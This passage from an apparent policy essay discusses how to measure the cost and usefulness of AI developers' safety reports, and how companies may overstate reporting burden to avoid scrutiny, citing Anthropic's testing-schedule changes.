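| Measure | What it shows | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per report, split into testing, writing and approval | Where the time goes | Record hours for two weeks each quarter, not all year |
| Share of reports that changed a decision | Whether readers use them | A report can be useful because it confirms a decision |
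| Days between the newest evidence and the reader's decision | Whether approval makes findings stale | A short delay may mean that nobody checked the report |
| Share of serious cases that someone read within a day | Whether reviewers can keep up | Include planted cases, because the real total is unknown |
| Share of answers that repeat the previous report | Whether staff are copying | Repeated answers are fine if someone has confirmed them |

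Readers are likely to overstate how much a report influenced them, especially if they asked for it. An executive could instead write down her provisional decision before she opens each report and her final decision afterwards. If three out of 20 reports change her decision, the measured share is 15%, but with so few reports the true share could be from about 3% to 38%. The company therefore shouldn't abolish a report on this evidence alone.

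Hours per changed decision can be misleading too, because it ignores how much each decision matters. If a weekly dashboard takes six hours to prepare and changes two decisions a year, that is 156 hours per decision. If two risk reports take 600 hours each and change three decisions between them, that is 400 hours per decision. The dashboard looks more efficient, but its two decisions may have been about rerunning a test, while the risk reports may have led the developer to stop a dangerous release.

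### When companies plead burden to avoid scrutiny

Companies have a reason to exaggerate the burden, since they pay for the reports while the public gets much of the benefit. Outsiders can't easily check how long the work takes. Anthropic could be suspected of exaggerating in 2024, when its tests were three days late and it responded by adding three months to the interval between tests. Its explanation about rushed work is plausible, but it published no figures on staff time or on how much the tests improved.

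Cost is rarely a good excuse for a large developer. At $300 an hour, a 600-hour report costs $180,000. Four a year would cost $720,000, or about 0.14% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large under California law. The shortage of people who understand the tests is a better argument, because a company can't train new experts in a few weeks, though it can hire more over a year or two.

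Evidence from banking also suggests that scrutiny can improve reporting rather than mainly produce paperwork. Gara and colleagues found that banks shared more useful information after inspections. A regulator who hears that reports are getting worse could therefore visit the company and look at its records, rather than ask for less.

A company may also present a weaker commitment as a simpler process. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, though Zvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. Anthropic justified the change mainly by citing competition rather than the burden of reporting. But the same document also changed the reporting schedule, so readers needed to judge the two changes separately.

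A company with a genuine complaint about the reporting burden should be willing to show how many hours each requirement takes and which tests it would improve with the time saved. It should keep the underlying records and let auditors see them, so that a shorter report doesn't reduce access to the facts. The people who receive the report should decide what to cut, since they know what they use. They could also approve cuts for a year at a time, with the old requirement returning automatically unless the company shows that its tests have improved.
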